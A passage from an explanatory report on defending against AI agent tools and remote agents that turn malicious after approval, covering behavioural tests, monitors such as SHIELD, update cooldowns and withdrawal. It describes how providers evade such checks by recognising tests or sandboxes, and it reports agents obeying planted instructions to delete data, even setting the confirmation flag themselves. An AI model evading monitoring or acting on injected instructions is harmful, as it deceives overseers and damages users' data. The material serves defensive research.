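An honest tool can also have a distance above zero if its answers vary from one call to the next. The *margin* is the altered tool's expected distance minus the honest tool's. The converter always gives the same answer to a given input, so its margin is 0.16 under the first score and 0.8 under the second. The margin also depends on the test inputs, and is zero if an altered tool misbehaves only on inputs outside the bank.

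### How many tests it takes

Chen and colleagues first consider a host that must find the genuine tool among impostors with the same description. The host sends every candidate the same test inputs and picks the one with the smallest distance. With *N* candidates, a margin of *γ* and an error limit of *δ*, the number of tests *m* must satisfy

**m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)**

The formula accounts for sampling error. If every measured distance is within *γ*/2 of its true value, the genuine tool must be the nearest. The chance that one candidate's measurement is off by more than *γ*/2 is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). Multiplying this by *N* bounds the chance that any candidate's measurement is that far off, and requiring the result to be below *δ* gives the formula.

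For 10 candidates and a 5% error limit, ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) is about 5.99. At a margin of 0.5, the host needs more than 8 × 5.99 = 47.9 tests, so 48. At a margin of 0.1, it needs 1,199. Each candidate must answer every test, which takes 480 calls in the first case and 11,990 in the second.

Extra impostors add little to the number of tests per candidate. With 100 candidates instead of 10, the host needs 67 tests at a margin of 0.5. But halving the margin quadruples the number of tests. The attacker decides how much to change, so the customer can't know the margin in advance.

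### When only one endpoint is left

A customer of the booking agent usually has one endpoint under a trusted name, and the genuine version may no longer exist anywhere. The host can't pick the nearest candidate, so it has to decide whether the only one is near enough. ProbeID accepts the tool if its measured distance is no more than the honest tool's usual distance plus an allowance for sampling error:

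**ε = √( ln(2 / δ) / (2m) )**

It refuses an altered tool with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* if the margin is greater than 2*ε*. For a 5% error limit, this gives:

| Tests | Allowance (ε) | Margin needed for the guarantee (2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.51 | 1.03, which is impossible |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With 32 tests, the altered converter is sure to meet the condition only under the stricter score, because 0.8 is above 0.48 and 0.16 is not. With 512 tests, it meets the condition under both scores. A tool with a smaller margin may still fail the check, but the customer can't count on it. A tool with a margin of zero always passes.

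### Experiments with altered tools

Chen and colleagues tested the single-endpoint check in a working agent. The agent carried out 16 tasks with tools from four servers, including a unit converter and a medical calculator. The researchers then replaced those servers with altered versions that kept the same names and descriptions. They repeated each of the agent's calls on the genuine server to see which answers were wrong. A task counted as *tainted* if at least one wrong answer reached the agent.

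| Check | Test calls | Wrong answers that reached the agent | Tainted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 |
| First score, whole bank (up to 512 tests per tool) | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 |
| Stricter score, up to 32 tests per tool | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 |

Tainted tasks fell from 15 to 9 in each of the three repetitions, and neither form of the check refused a genuine tool. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because there were only 16 tasks. The reported 95% interval for the reduction runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

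The stricter score did about as well with a fifteenth of the test calls, because these tools give repeatable answers and each alteration affected only part of an answer. The researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results and ran it only once, so the difference between 8 and 9 tasks means little. Either version needs many test calls. Testing the whole bank took about 95 for every call the agent made in a run with honest servers.

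Two altered tools passed every check. One calculated the determinant of a stored matrix, but the test inputs named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered versions both reported that the matrix did not exist. The other converted batches of units. The test software could generate only seven different inputs for this tool, and none used a conversion that the attacker had altered. Running more tests drawn from the same sets of inputs would not have helped. Someone who knew how customers used the tools could probably have written better inputs in a few minutes.

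The benchmark's task success score was 100% in every run, including runs with wrong answers. A company that judged its agent by whether it finished its tasks would not have noticed the wrong answers.

The researchers then tested 38 more tools under rules they had fixed in advance. The check reliably caught large changes, but when an alteration affected only one input in 20, it accepted 14 of 22 altered tools that ran locally. A stricter statistical rule, added afterwards, caught all 14 by using the whole bank with no allowance for sampling error. It also refused every harmless update that changed a tool's answers, such as a new field or a reworded error message. After each refusal, someone has to review the new behaviour and record a new bank.

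### Ordinary tools also change their answers

To find out how often real tools change, Chen and colleagues recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers. They sent the same inputs again eleven times over eleven weeks, with each server fixed at its original version number. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

| Tools | What changed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
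| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecasts and air quality | The weather |
| A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | Its distance rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | The online service behind it, for reasons the researchers did not identify |
| Two file tools and one tool from MCP's reference server | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation that brought in a different version of a supporting library |

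The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven, so 7 in 59 is a rate of drift and doesn't measure the frequency of rug pulls. It does show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. The documentation tool ran the same local program throughout, but its answers came from a service that someone else could change.

The researchers also applied a 32-test version of the check to the final set of answers, and it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded test, and with one test the allowance exceeds the greatest possible distance. Tools that accept few different inputs are therefore hard to check this way, however much they change.

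### What repeated tests miss

**Hidden copying leaves the answers unchanged**, so the distance from the record is zero and ProbeID would accept the agent no matter how many tests it ran. For the operator of an agent that handles personal data, this attack is probably the most attractive, since it also gives customers no reason to complain.

**Random tests can miss a provider that misbehaves only on rare inputs.** If a tool gives unaltered answers on a share *ρ* of inputs, *m* random tests have a probability of 1 − *ρ*^*m* of finding at least one altered answer. If 90% of answers are unaltered, 16 tests have an 81% chance of finding one. If the tool alters its answer on one input in 10,000, 512 tests have about a 5% chance. Finding one altered answer may not lead to a refusal, because the single-endpoint check allows some difference.

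Changes aimed at certain users are even harder to find. A tester with a different account will never receive the altered answers, just as they would never see a card that a server shows only to chosen readers. A provider that plans to change its program on a certain date will pass every test before then, so a customer has to keep testing after approval.

The Deadbugz server, which changed its metadata after three tool calls, shows that tests can sometimes trigger the change they are meant to detect. According to Fogel, the server counted calls separately for each client. A tester who made four or more calls would have triggered the change, but only in the metadata sent to that tester. Comparing the tools' results would probably not have revealed it, since Fogel reports no change to them. The tester would have needed to fetch the tool definitions again at the end of the test, which adds little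 work to any behavioural check.

**A provider may recognise the tests.** Every test reaches the provider's server, where the operator can look for unusual patterns. If the tests are always the same, an attacker can answer them correctly and change its responses to all other requests. To prevent this, ProbeID draws a secret sample from a bank of test inputs, but repeated checks gradually reveal the bank. The agent experiment used the whole bank every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an attacker who learns the inputs and adapts.

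Hiding the exact test questions may not be enough if the attacker knows what kind of questions to expect. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied tests that customers use to check which language model a service runs. They fine-tuned a weaker, cheaper model to pass as a stronger one. The attacker knew the type of question and the scoring method, but not the particular questions. The tuned model consistently passed representative tests and remained useful for ordinary work.

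An easier option for the operator of a booking agent is to keep the approved program running and send it any request that looks like a test. A tester can make tests harder to recognise by using an ordinary customer account, realistic names and dates, and irregular timing. None of the published experiments described here shows how well these disguises work against a provider that is looking for them.

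**Tests can have side effects.** A test of the booking agent could reserve a room and charge a card. A test can also change the results of later tests. Chen and colleagues tried a counter that added to a running total with each call, so the same input gave a different answer every time. ProbeID failed to recognise the genuine counter in all 30 trials in a shared session, but succeeded in all 30 when each round of tests started with a fresh copy.

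They recommend testing such tools in a sandbox that resets, or through a trial mode that performs no real action. This works well for software that the customer runs. With a remote agent, the operator has to provide the sandbox and knows that any request to it is a test, so a malicious operator could run the honest program there and the altered one in production. Small real bookings with free cancellation would provide better evidence, though a customer could make far fewer of them.

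### Agents whose answers vary

ProbeID works best when a tool returns the same labelled fields every time. A booking agent built on a language model might write "Two rooms are free" one day and "There are two rooms available" the next. ProbeID counts two pieces of text as completely different unless they match exactly, so an unchanged agent could appear to have changed. Raising the threshold to allow for this would hide real changes. One weather tool in the 38-tool study varied so much that the original rule accepted it even after the researchers had altered every answer.

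For such services, a tester can compare sets of answers instead of single ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that works this way:

1. It sends a fixed set of questions to a model service several times each, making 800 short requests in total.
2. It converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style.
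3. It repeats this every few hours and measures how far the new set of answers is from the first.
4. It mixes the two sets together and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely differ as much as the real sets do, the service has probably changed.
5. It combines the evidence from successive rounds and reports a change once that evidence passes a threshold.

In controlled tests, the monitor detected a different model, a new version and a change of supporting software in the round after each change. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change to the setting that controls how random the answers are. On live services, it reported changes at one provider in nearly every round and none at another, although both offered the same model. A third provider confirmed that one alert coincided with a switch to different hardware. The method is sensitive, but many of its alerts would have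 nothing to do with an attack.

It also tests the language model more than the whole agent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that behavioural evidence about a model does not authenticate the complete path to a remote service. An operator could leave the model unchanged and change the software that receives its output, for example to add a fee to every booking.

Testing whole tasks would catch the fee, but it takes many runs because an agent sometimes fails by chance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds an inconclusive result to the usual pass and fail. Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each task, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. A set of 50 tasks therefore needs 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at $5 to $15 per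 run.

That is a high estimate for simple agents, since Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. Stopping as soon as the evidence was clear also cut the number of runs by 78%. However, Bhardwaj's most sensitive method compares records of the steps and tools an agent used. A company can collect these records for its own agent, but A2A doesn't give it access to those of someone else's agent.

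A customer of the booking agent would probably do better to test a few facts that should stay the same, whatever the wording. The host could check that the hotel exists, that the price matches the hotel's own website, and that the agent doesn't ask for a passport number during a search. These checks would miss subtle changes, but they would cause few false alarms and need few resources.

### Watching live answers instead

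A host can also compare the answers to its ordinary requests with earlier answers. This *passive monitoring* sends no test traffic for the provider to recognise, and it examines the answers the customer receives, including any the provider has altered only for that customer.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, tested a monitor of this kind called SHIELD. Their MCP servers gave honest answers for the first part of a session and then began to corrupt them, while the tool definitions stayed the same. SHIELD learned what was normal from the honest part and examined later answers in three stages:

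- **Structure:** it looks for missing fields and unexpectedly empty results.
- **Statistics:** it looks for numbers outside their earlier range and an unusual number of records.
- **Meaning:** a language model compares the answer with an earlier honest one and with the user's task.

If a stage raises a serious enough warning, SHIELD blocks the answer before the agent reads it. The researchers ran 360 test cases on each of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack succeeded if its effect appeared in the agent's final answer. The table shows some of the nine types of attack:

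| What the server did after turning | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the meaning, such as "in stock" to "out of stock" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Left out instructions for protecting private data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Shifted values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Returned genuine data about the wrong thing | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Withheld the data | 94–100%, depending on the model | 94–100% |
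| **All nine types** | **69.5%** | **42.7%** |

SHIELD helped, but more than 40% of attacks still succeeded. Genuine data about the wrong thing is hard to spot. If the booking agent returned correct details for a different hotel, every field would look plausible. When a server withheld data, SHIELD could stop the agent from asking repeatedly, but it couldn't supply the missing data.

The results also depended on the kind of data. SHIELD cut the success rate of attacks from 73.8% to 28.9% on financial tasks, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% on software repositories. Repository tools return long answers with many fields, which makes it harder to learn what is normal.

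SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this low, but agents make many calls. If the errors were independent, a session of ten honest calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure may be lower because errors probably cluster in certain tools. Still, a host that stopped work at every alarm would frustrate its users.

The researchers argue that the honest phase makes agents less suspicious, but their reported results don't establish this because they include no comparison with servers that corrupted the first answer. The honest phase does help the monitor, because the attacker's good behaviour during vetting creates the record that later exposes the change. An attacker can still avoid detection by shifting answers so slowly that each one looks normal, unless the monitor also keeps the record from the time of approval. The same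 applies to gradual edits to a description.

All the test cases involved looking up information, and none involved a purchase or another action that is hard to undo. A passive monitor examines the booking agent's answer only after the host has sent the request. It might stop the host from accepting a false confirmation, but the operator would already have the guest's payment details.

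## Delaying updates, limiting access and withdrawing agents

Employees still need hotel rooms after a check detects a change in the booking agent. The host can keep using the approved card while someone reviews the new one, or it can suspend the agent and refuse all bookings until the review is over.

If only the description has changed, keeping the old card is usually better, because the model keeps reading approved text and the reviewer can take a day to check the new wording. Holding back a new endpoint is riskier because bookings may fail. Some findings justify suspending the agent immediately. A card signed with an unknown key suggests that someone else may control the provider's domain, and a failed test of the agent's answers points to a problem in the program that hosts are already calling.

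### Why the old card doesn't bring back the old agent

OpenAI's plugin directory holds changed definitions in this way and checks each tool separately. In OpenAI's example, the developer of a notes plugin adds a tool that creates notes, gives the search tool a new folder option and deletes an archiving tool. The next scan removes the deleted tool immediately. If the new tool passes the automated checks but the search change doesn't, users get the new tool and keep the old search definition.

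Their searches still go to the developer's live server, which may already be running the new program. OpenAI asks developers to keep that program compatible with the old definition, but it can't hold back new code the way it does new text.

Customers who have the agent's files can keep running the version that a reviewer approved, but those files may still fetch something else when they run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a script named a package it needed without specifying the version. At review, the package was harmless or did not yet exist. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the script would install on its next run. Specifying the version in the script prevents this, but a remote agent's customers can't do that for packages on the provider's server.

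### How long to wait before updating

Several package managers can refuse to install any version less than a few days old. This waiting period, or *cooldown*, gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malicious releases. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* recommends a one-day cooldown and lists five recent attacks that it would have blocked. The table adds the email-stealing postmark-mcp package and the cloned Paperclip skills, both described earlier.

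| Malicious release | Time before discovery or removal | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| Bitwarden CLI, April 2026 | 93 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| axios, March 2026 | 2–3 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4–5 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
| node-ipc, May 2026 | Under 24 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
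| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Up to 8 days | Probably too short | Possibly too short |
| Paperclip clones, July 2026 | About 3 weeks | **Too short** | **Too short** |

Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a delay chosen for popular packages may be too short for agent tools and skills. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, so people notice a malicious version quickly, while far fewer people were watching postmark-mcp.

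Other evidence also supports delaying updates by more than a day. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of ten supply-chain attacks had a window of less than a week, so the other two lasted at least a week. Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on how long the malware listed in GitHub's database of security advisories went undetected. All these figures exclude undiscovered attacks.

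One advantage of a cooldown over a signature check is that it doesn't depend on knowing whom to trust. According to AWS, several of the malicious releases on its list carried valid records of where and how they were built.

However, Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) predicts that patient attackers will keep their malware inactive until the waiting period ends. Code that does nothing during installation also takes longer to discover.

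### When the update is a security fix

On 3 December 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a maximum-severity flaw in software for building websites. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit it within hours. A company with an affected website and a strict seven-day cooldown on updates would have remained exposed for a week after the fix came out. *YUL* (2026) points out that delaying routine updates carries the same risk, since each day of waiting is another day on a version whose flaws may be public.

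The usual answer is to exempt urgent fixes from the delay. The package manager pnpm (2025) lets a developer exempt one version of one package. AWS offers sample scripts that look up packages with known flaws and update them without waiting. The Python script installs a version known to contain the fix, but the npm script installs the latest version, which could be a malicious release from an hour earlier. Naming the fixed version there too would be safer. The exemption should also rest on an independent security advisory, because an attacker can call any release urgent.

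Few projects had adopted cooldowns by the spring of 2026. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, had adopted its cooldown in the ten months after GitHub released it. Most of the projects that kept a general delay chose seven days, and few set different delays for large and small updates. One other project had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect.

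### Waiting and staged release for remote agents

A cooldown is less useful for a remote agent. Anyone can download a new npm package and read it during the wait, but outsiders can't download or read the program behind the booking agent. If the provider changes only the program, there is no new card, so the waiting period never begins. A marketplace that holds a changed card for a week also needs someone to examine it in that time.

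A company can instead use a *staged release*, trying the new card on a small group of employees first. Suppose employees make 400 bookings a day and a malicious card takes two days to discover. Giving everyone the card at once would expose 800 bookings, while a trial with 5% of employees would expose 40.

The trial may also miss the attack. If the card causes a visible problem in one booking out of 100, a trial of 40 bookings has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of showing at least one. Staging also limits only the effects of the new text, not those of a changed program.

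### ERC-8172's delay for agent metadata

Under the blockchain registry standard ERC-8004, an agent's owner can replace the address of its registration file at any time. Cyberpaisa, in *ERC-8172*, proposed an optional extension that would delay the replacement. Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*, explains how it works:

1. The owner submits a new address. The registry publishes a notice with the old and new addresses and the point at which the change can take effect.
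2. Until then, the old address remains in force, and the owner can cancel the change.
3. After that point, anyone can activate the new address.

Antoine's example uses a delay of 300 blocks, or about an hour on Ethereum's main network. During that hour, customers can examine the new file and stop sending work to the agent, but they can't veto the change.

ERC-8172 sets no minimum delay, so whoever deploys a registry can choose zero. The delay also applies only to changes in the registration file's address. If the booking company's file is at an ordinary web address, the company can rewrite the file without triggering the delay. Some storage systems prevent this by deriving a file's address from its contents, but the file may still link to an Agent Card that the company can edit freely. The proposal would therefore not delay the most likely changes to the booking agent. In March 2026 it was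 still awaiting a final reviewer.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines a notice for changes to metadata stored on the blockchain, and QuickNode reports that deployed registries issue another notice when the file's address is set. Monitors can already learn of such a change after it happens, and ERC-8172 would notify them in advance. Antoine, whose article promotes a blockchain monitoring product, also argues that ERC-8004 gives no standard notice when metadata changes, but this appears to be wrong.

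### Limiting what a malicious agent can do

A host can also reduce the harm from a change that nobody has detected. The booking agent needs only a city and dates to search for a room. The host can withhold the guest's name until the employee picks a hotel, and the payment details until the employee confirms the booking. Ordinary software should assemble each message from a fixed list of fields, because a model that writes the message freely may include whatever the agent requests. The host can also supply a single-use card number capped at the quoted price. A malicious operator would still learn who is travelling, where and when.

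Credentials can be limited in the same way. If the agent adds each stay to the employee's calendar, it needs permission to create events but not to read existing ones. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who steals it the next day. This protection is weaker if the agent can renew the token by itself, so suspending the agent must also stop renewals.

A list of approved outgoing destinations would have blocked the extra transmission in Keysight's experiment. It would also stop the host from sending data to a changed endpoint until someone approved the new address. It doesn't help when the attacker uses an approved route, as in the WhatsApp demonstration and the postmark-mcp theft, so tools that send messages need limits on recipients as well as on servers. No such list can control what the booking company does with the data it receives.

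Finally, the host can ask the employee to confirm the hotel, dates, total price and cancellation terms before it pays. The host should take these details from the request it is about to send, because a malicious agent could describe one booking and request another.

The confirmation also has to come from a person. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, asked agents to delete one note and planted an instruction to delete another. One of the five low-cost models they tested never deleted the extra note, while the other four did so in 479 of 960 runs. In some of these runs, the tool deleted notes only if the request included a confirmation setting. Even when the planted text didn't mention that setting, the models turned it on and deleted the extra note in 127 of 169 attempts.

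### How people and applications handle approval requests

Yao and colleagues found that 32 of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined about 1,700 applications and found that 37.2% can hold a tool call until the user approves it, while 77.2% let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance. Developers seem to prefer one decision at set-up to repeated interruptions, but that decision can't take account of later changes.

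Asking for approval more often also means interrupting users over tools that are not destructive. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools, such as ones that delete files or move money, with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced approval. If every application asked before using a tool that its server had not labelled as safe, this share would fall to 5.4%. But for tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation assumes that servers label their tools honestly.

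The best evidence on how people respond to update requests comes from software maintenance. Earlier research that Tanaka and colleagues summarise found that projects with automated update requests updated 1.6 times as often as others, yet accepted only about a third of the requests. Developers worried that updates would break their software and struggled to understand what each one would do. In another study, add-on automation accepted about 8% of Dependabot's requests. People who receive many requests may therefore ignore most of them or let software answer. These figures are for developers handling software updates and don't measure how often an office worker would approve a malicious card.

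Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue as a separate threat and recommend rules that software enforces. For the booking agent, the host could reject undeclared destinations and unnecessary data without asking anyone. One administrator could review changed cards for the whole company, so employees would confirm only their own payments.

### Withdrawing the booking agent

A customer who concludes that the agent has turned malicious shouldn't wait for a marketplace to remove it. An administrator can do the following:

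1. Block connections to the agent's endpoints, so that no more data reaches them even if a host still has the card.
2. Save the cards and logs for investigators, then delete the public and extended cards from every host and shared cache.
3. Revoke the agent's access to other accounts through the services that granted it, such as the calendar provider.
4. Cancel any reusable payment card that the agent received, and replace passwords or keys that its instructions could have led the host to disclose.
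5. Remove the provider's signing key from the trusted list and delete the stored approval, so that the agent needs a new review before it can return.

The booking company can revoke tokens that it issued itself, because it controls the system that accepts them. If an intruder has taken over the agent, the company should revoke these tokens to protect its customers' accounts. If the company is the attacker, customers have little reason to trust its promise to revoke them and should concentrate on protecting the accounts and cards that they control.

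Delisting mainly protects people who haven't adopted the agent yet. OpenAI lets publishers delete their own plugins and reserves the right to remove any plugin without notice. Anthropic lets publishers delist plugins from its directory themselves, but they have to send an email to delist a connector (Anthropic's name for a listed MCP server). Anthropic can remove either at any time. A delisted connector may remain usable, because anyone who has its address can add it without the directory.

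A withdrawal reaches stored copies only if each registry and host along the way passes it on. Blockchain registries could reduce the number of steps. ERC-8004 doesn't allow anyone to delete an agent's on-chain pointers, but Concordium's *CIS-8004*, a related proposal, includes a function for revoking an agent and logs every revocation. A host that monitored the log could suspend the agent without waiting for a marketplace to pass on the revocation.

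### What the directories' rules cover

The table compares the current rules of four directories. Anthropic has two rows because it treats connectors and plugins differently.

| Directory | A tool's description changes | The program on the provider's server changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugins | The old text stays until the new text passes automated checks | Takes effect at once |
| Anthropic connectors | Takes effect without resubmission | Takes effect at once |
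| Anthropic plugins | Anthropic rescans the files and serves the last published version meanwhile | The scan covers only the plugin's files |
| Official MCP Registry | The registry doesn't store tool descriptions | Not covered |
| ERC-8004 registries | The owner can change the registration file's address at will | Not covered |

OpenAI used to lock a published app's tool names and descriptions until the developer resubmitted the app, according to a rule quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a post on its developer forum. In another post, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer hesitated to make small improvements for fear of waiting another 90 days for approval. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* now describes daily scans, after which eligible changes go live automatically. This lets honest developers fix their tools much faster, but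 a changed description can reach users without a person reading it first.

OpenAI is stricter about changes to the server's address. One of its pages says that moving the server to a different domain requires a new plugin, and another tells developers to contact support to change the address. Under either rule, the provider can't redirect users to an unfamiliar domain on its own.

Anthropic leaves more of the checking to its users. It says that even a "Verified" connector has not had a security audit and that its tools can change after review. It advises users to watch for unexpected changes in behaviour. Its directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" but gives no interval. An older Anthropic page, *Manage your listing after publishing*, stated that connectors had "no scheduled re-review".

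The same policy does reduce the possible damage. It bans software that directs Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources, which would have excluded AIR's Stitch skill if reviewers had applied the rule. It also bans software that carries out financial transactions unless Anthropic agrees in writing, so a booking agent that charges cards would probably need Anthropic's permission.

Neither company commits in its rules to retesting a server's behaviour on a schedule or to telling existing users when an approved description changes. It is also unclear from the rules whether removing a listing cancels the access users have granted. A business that relies on either directory has to arrange the retesting, notification and cancellation of access itself.

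According to Shen and colleagues, general security frameworks don't fill the gap. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for AI agents, but a rug pull falls under several of its categories and fits none precisely. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and does not list specific threats. A company that follows either framework still has to decide which changes to an approved agent require a new review, who does the review, and whether the agent may keep running in the meantime.
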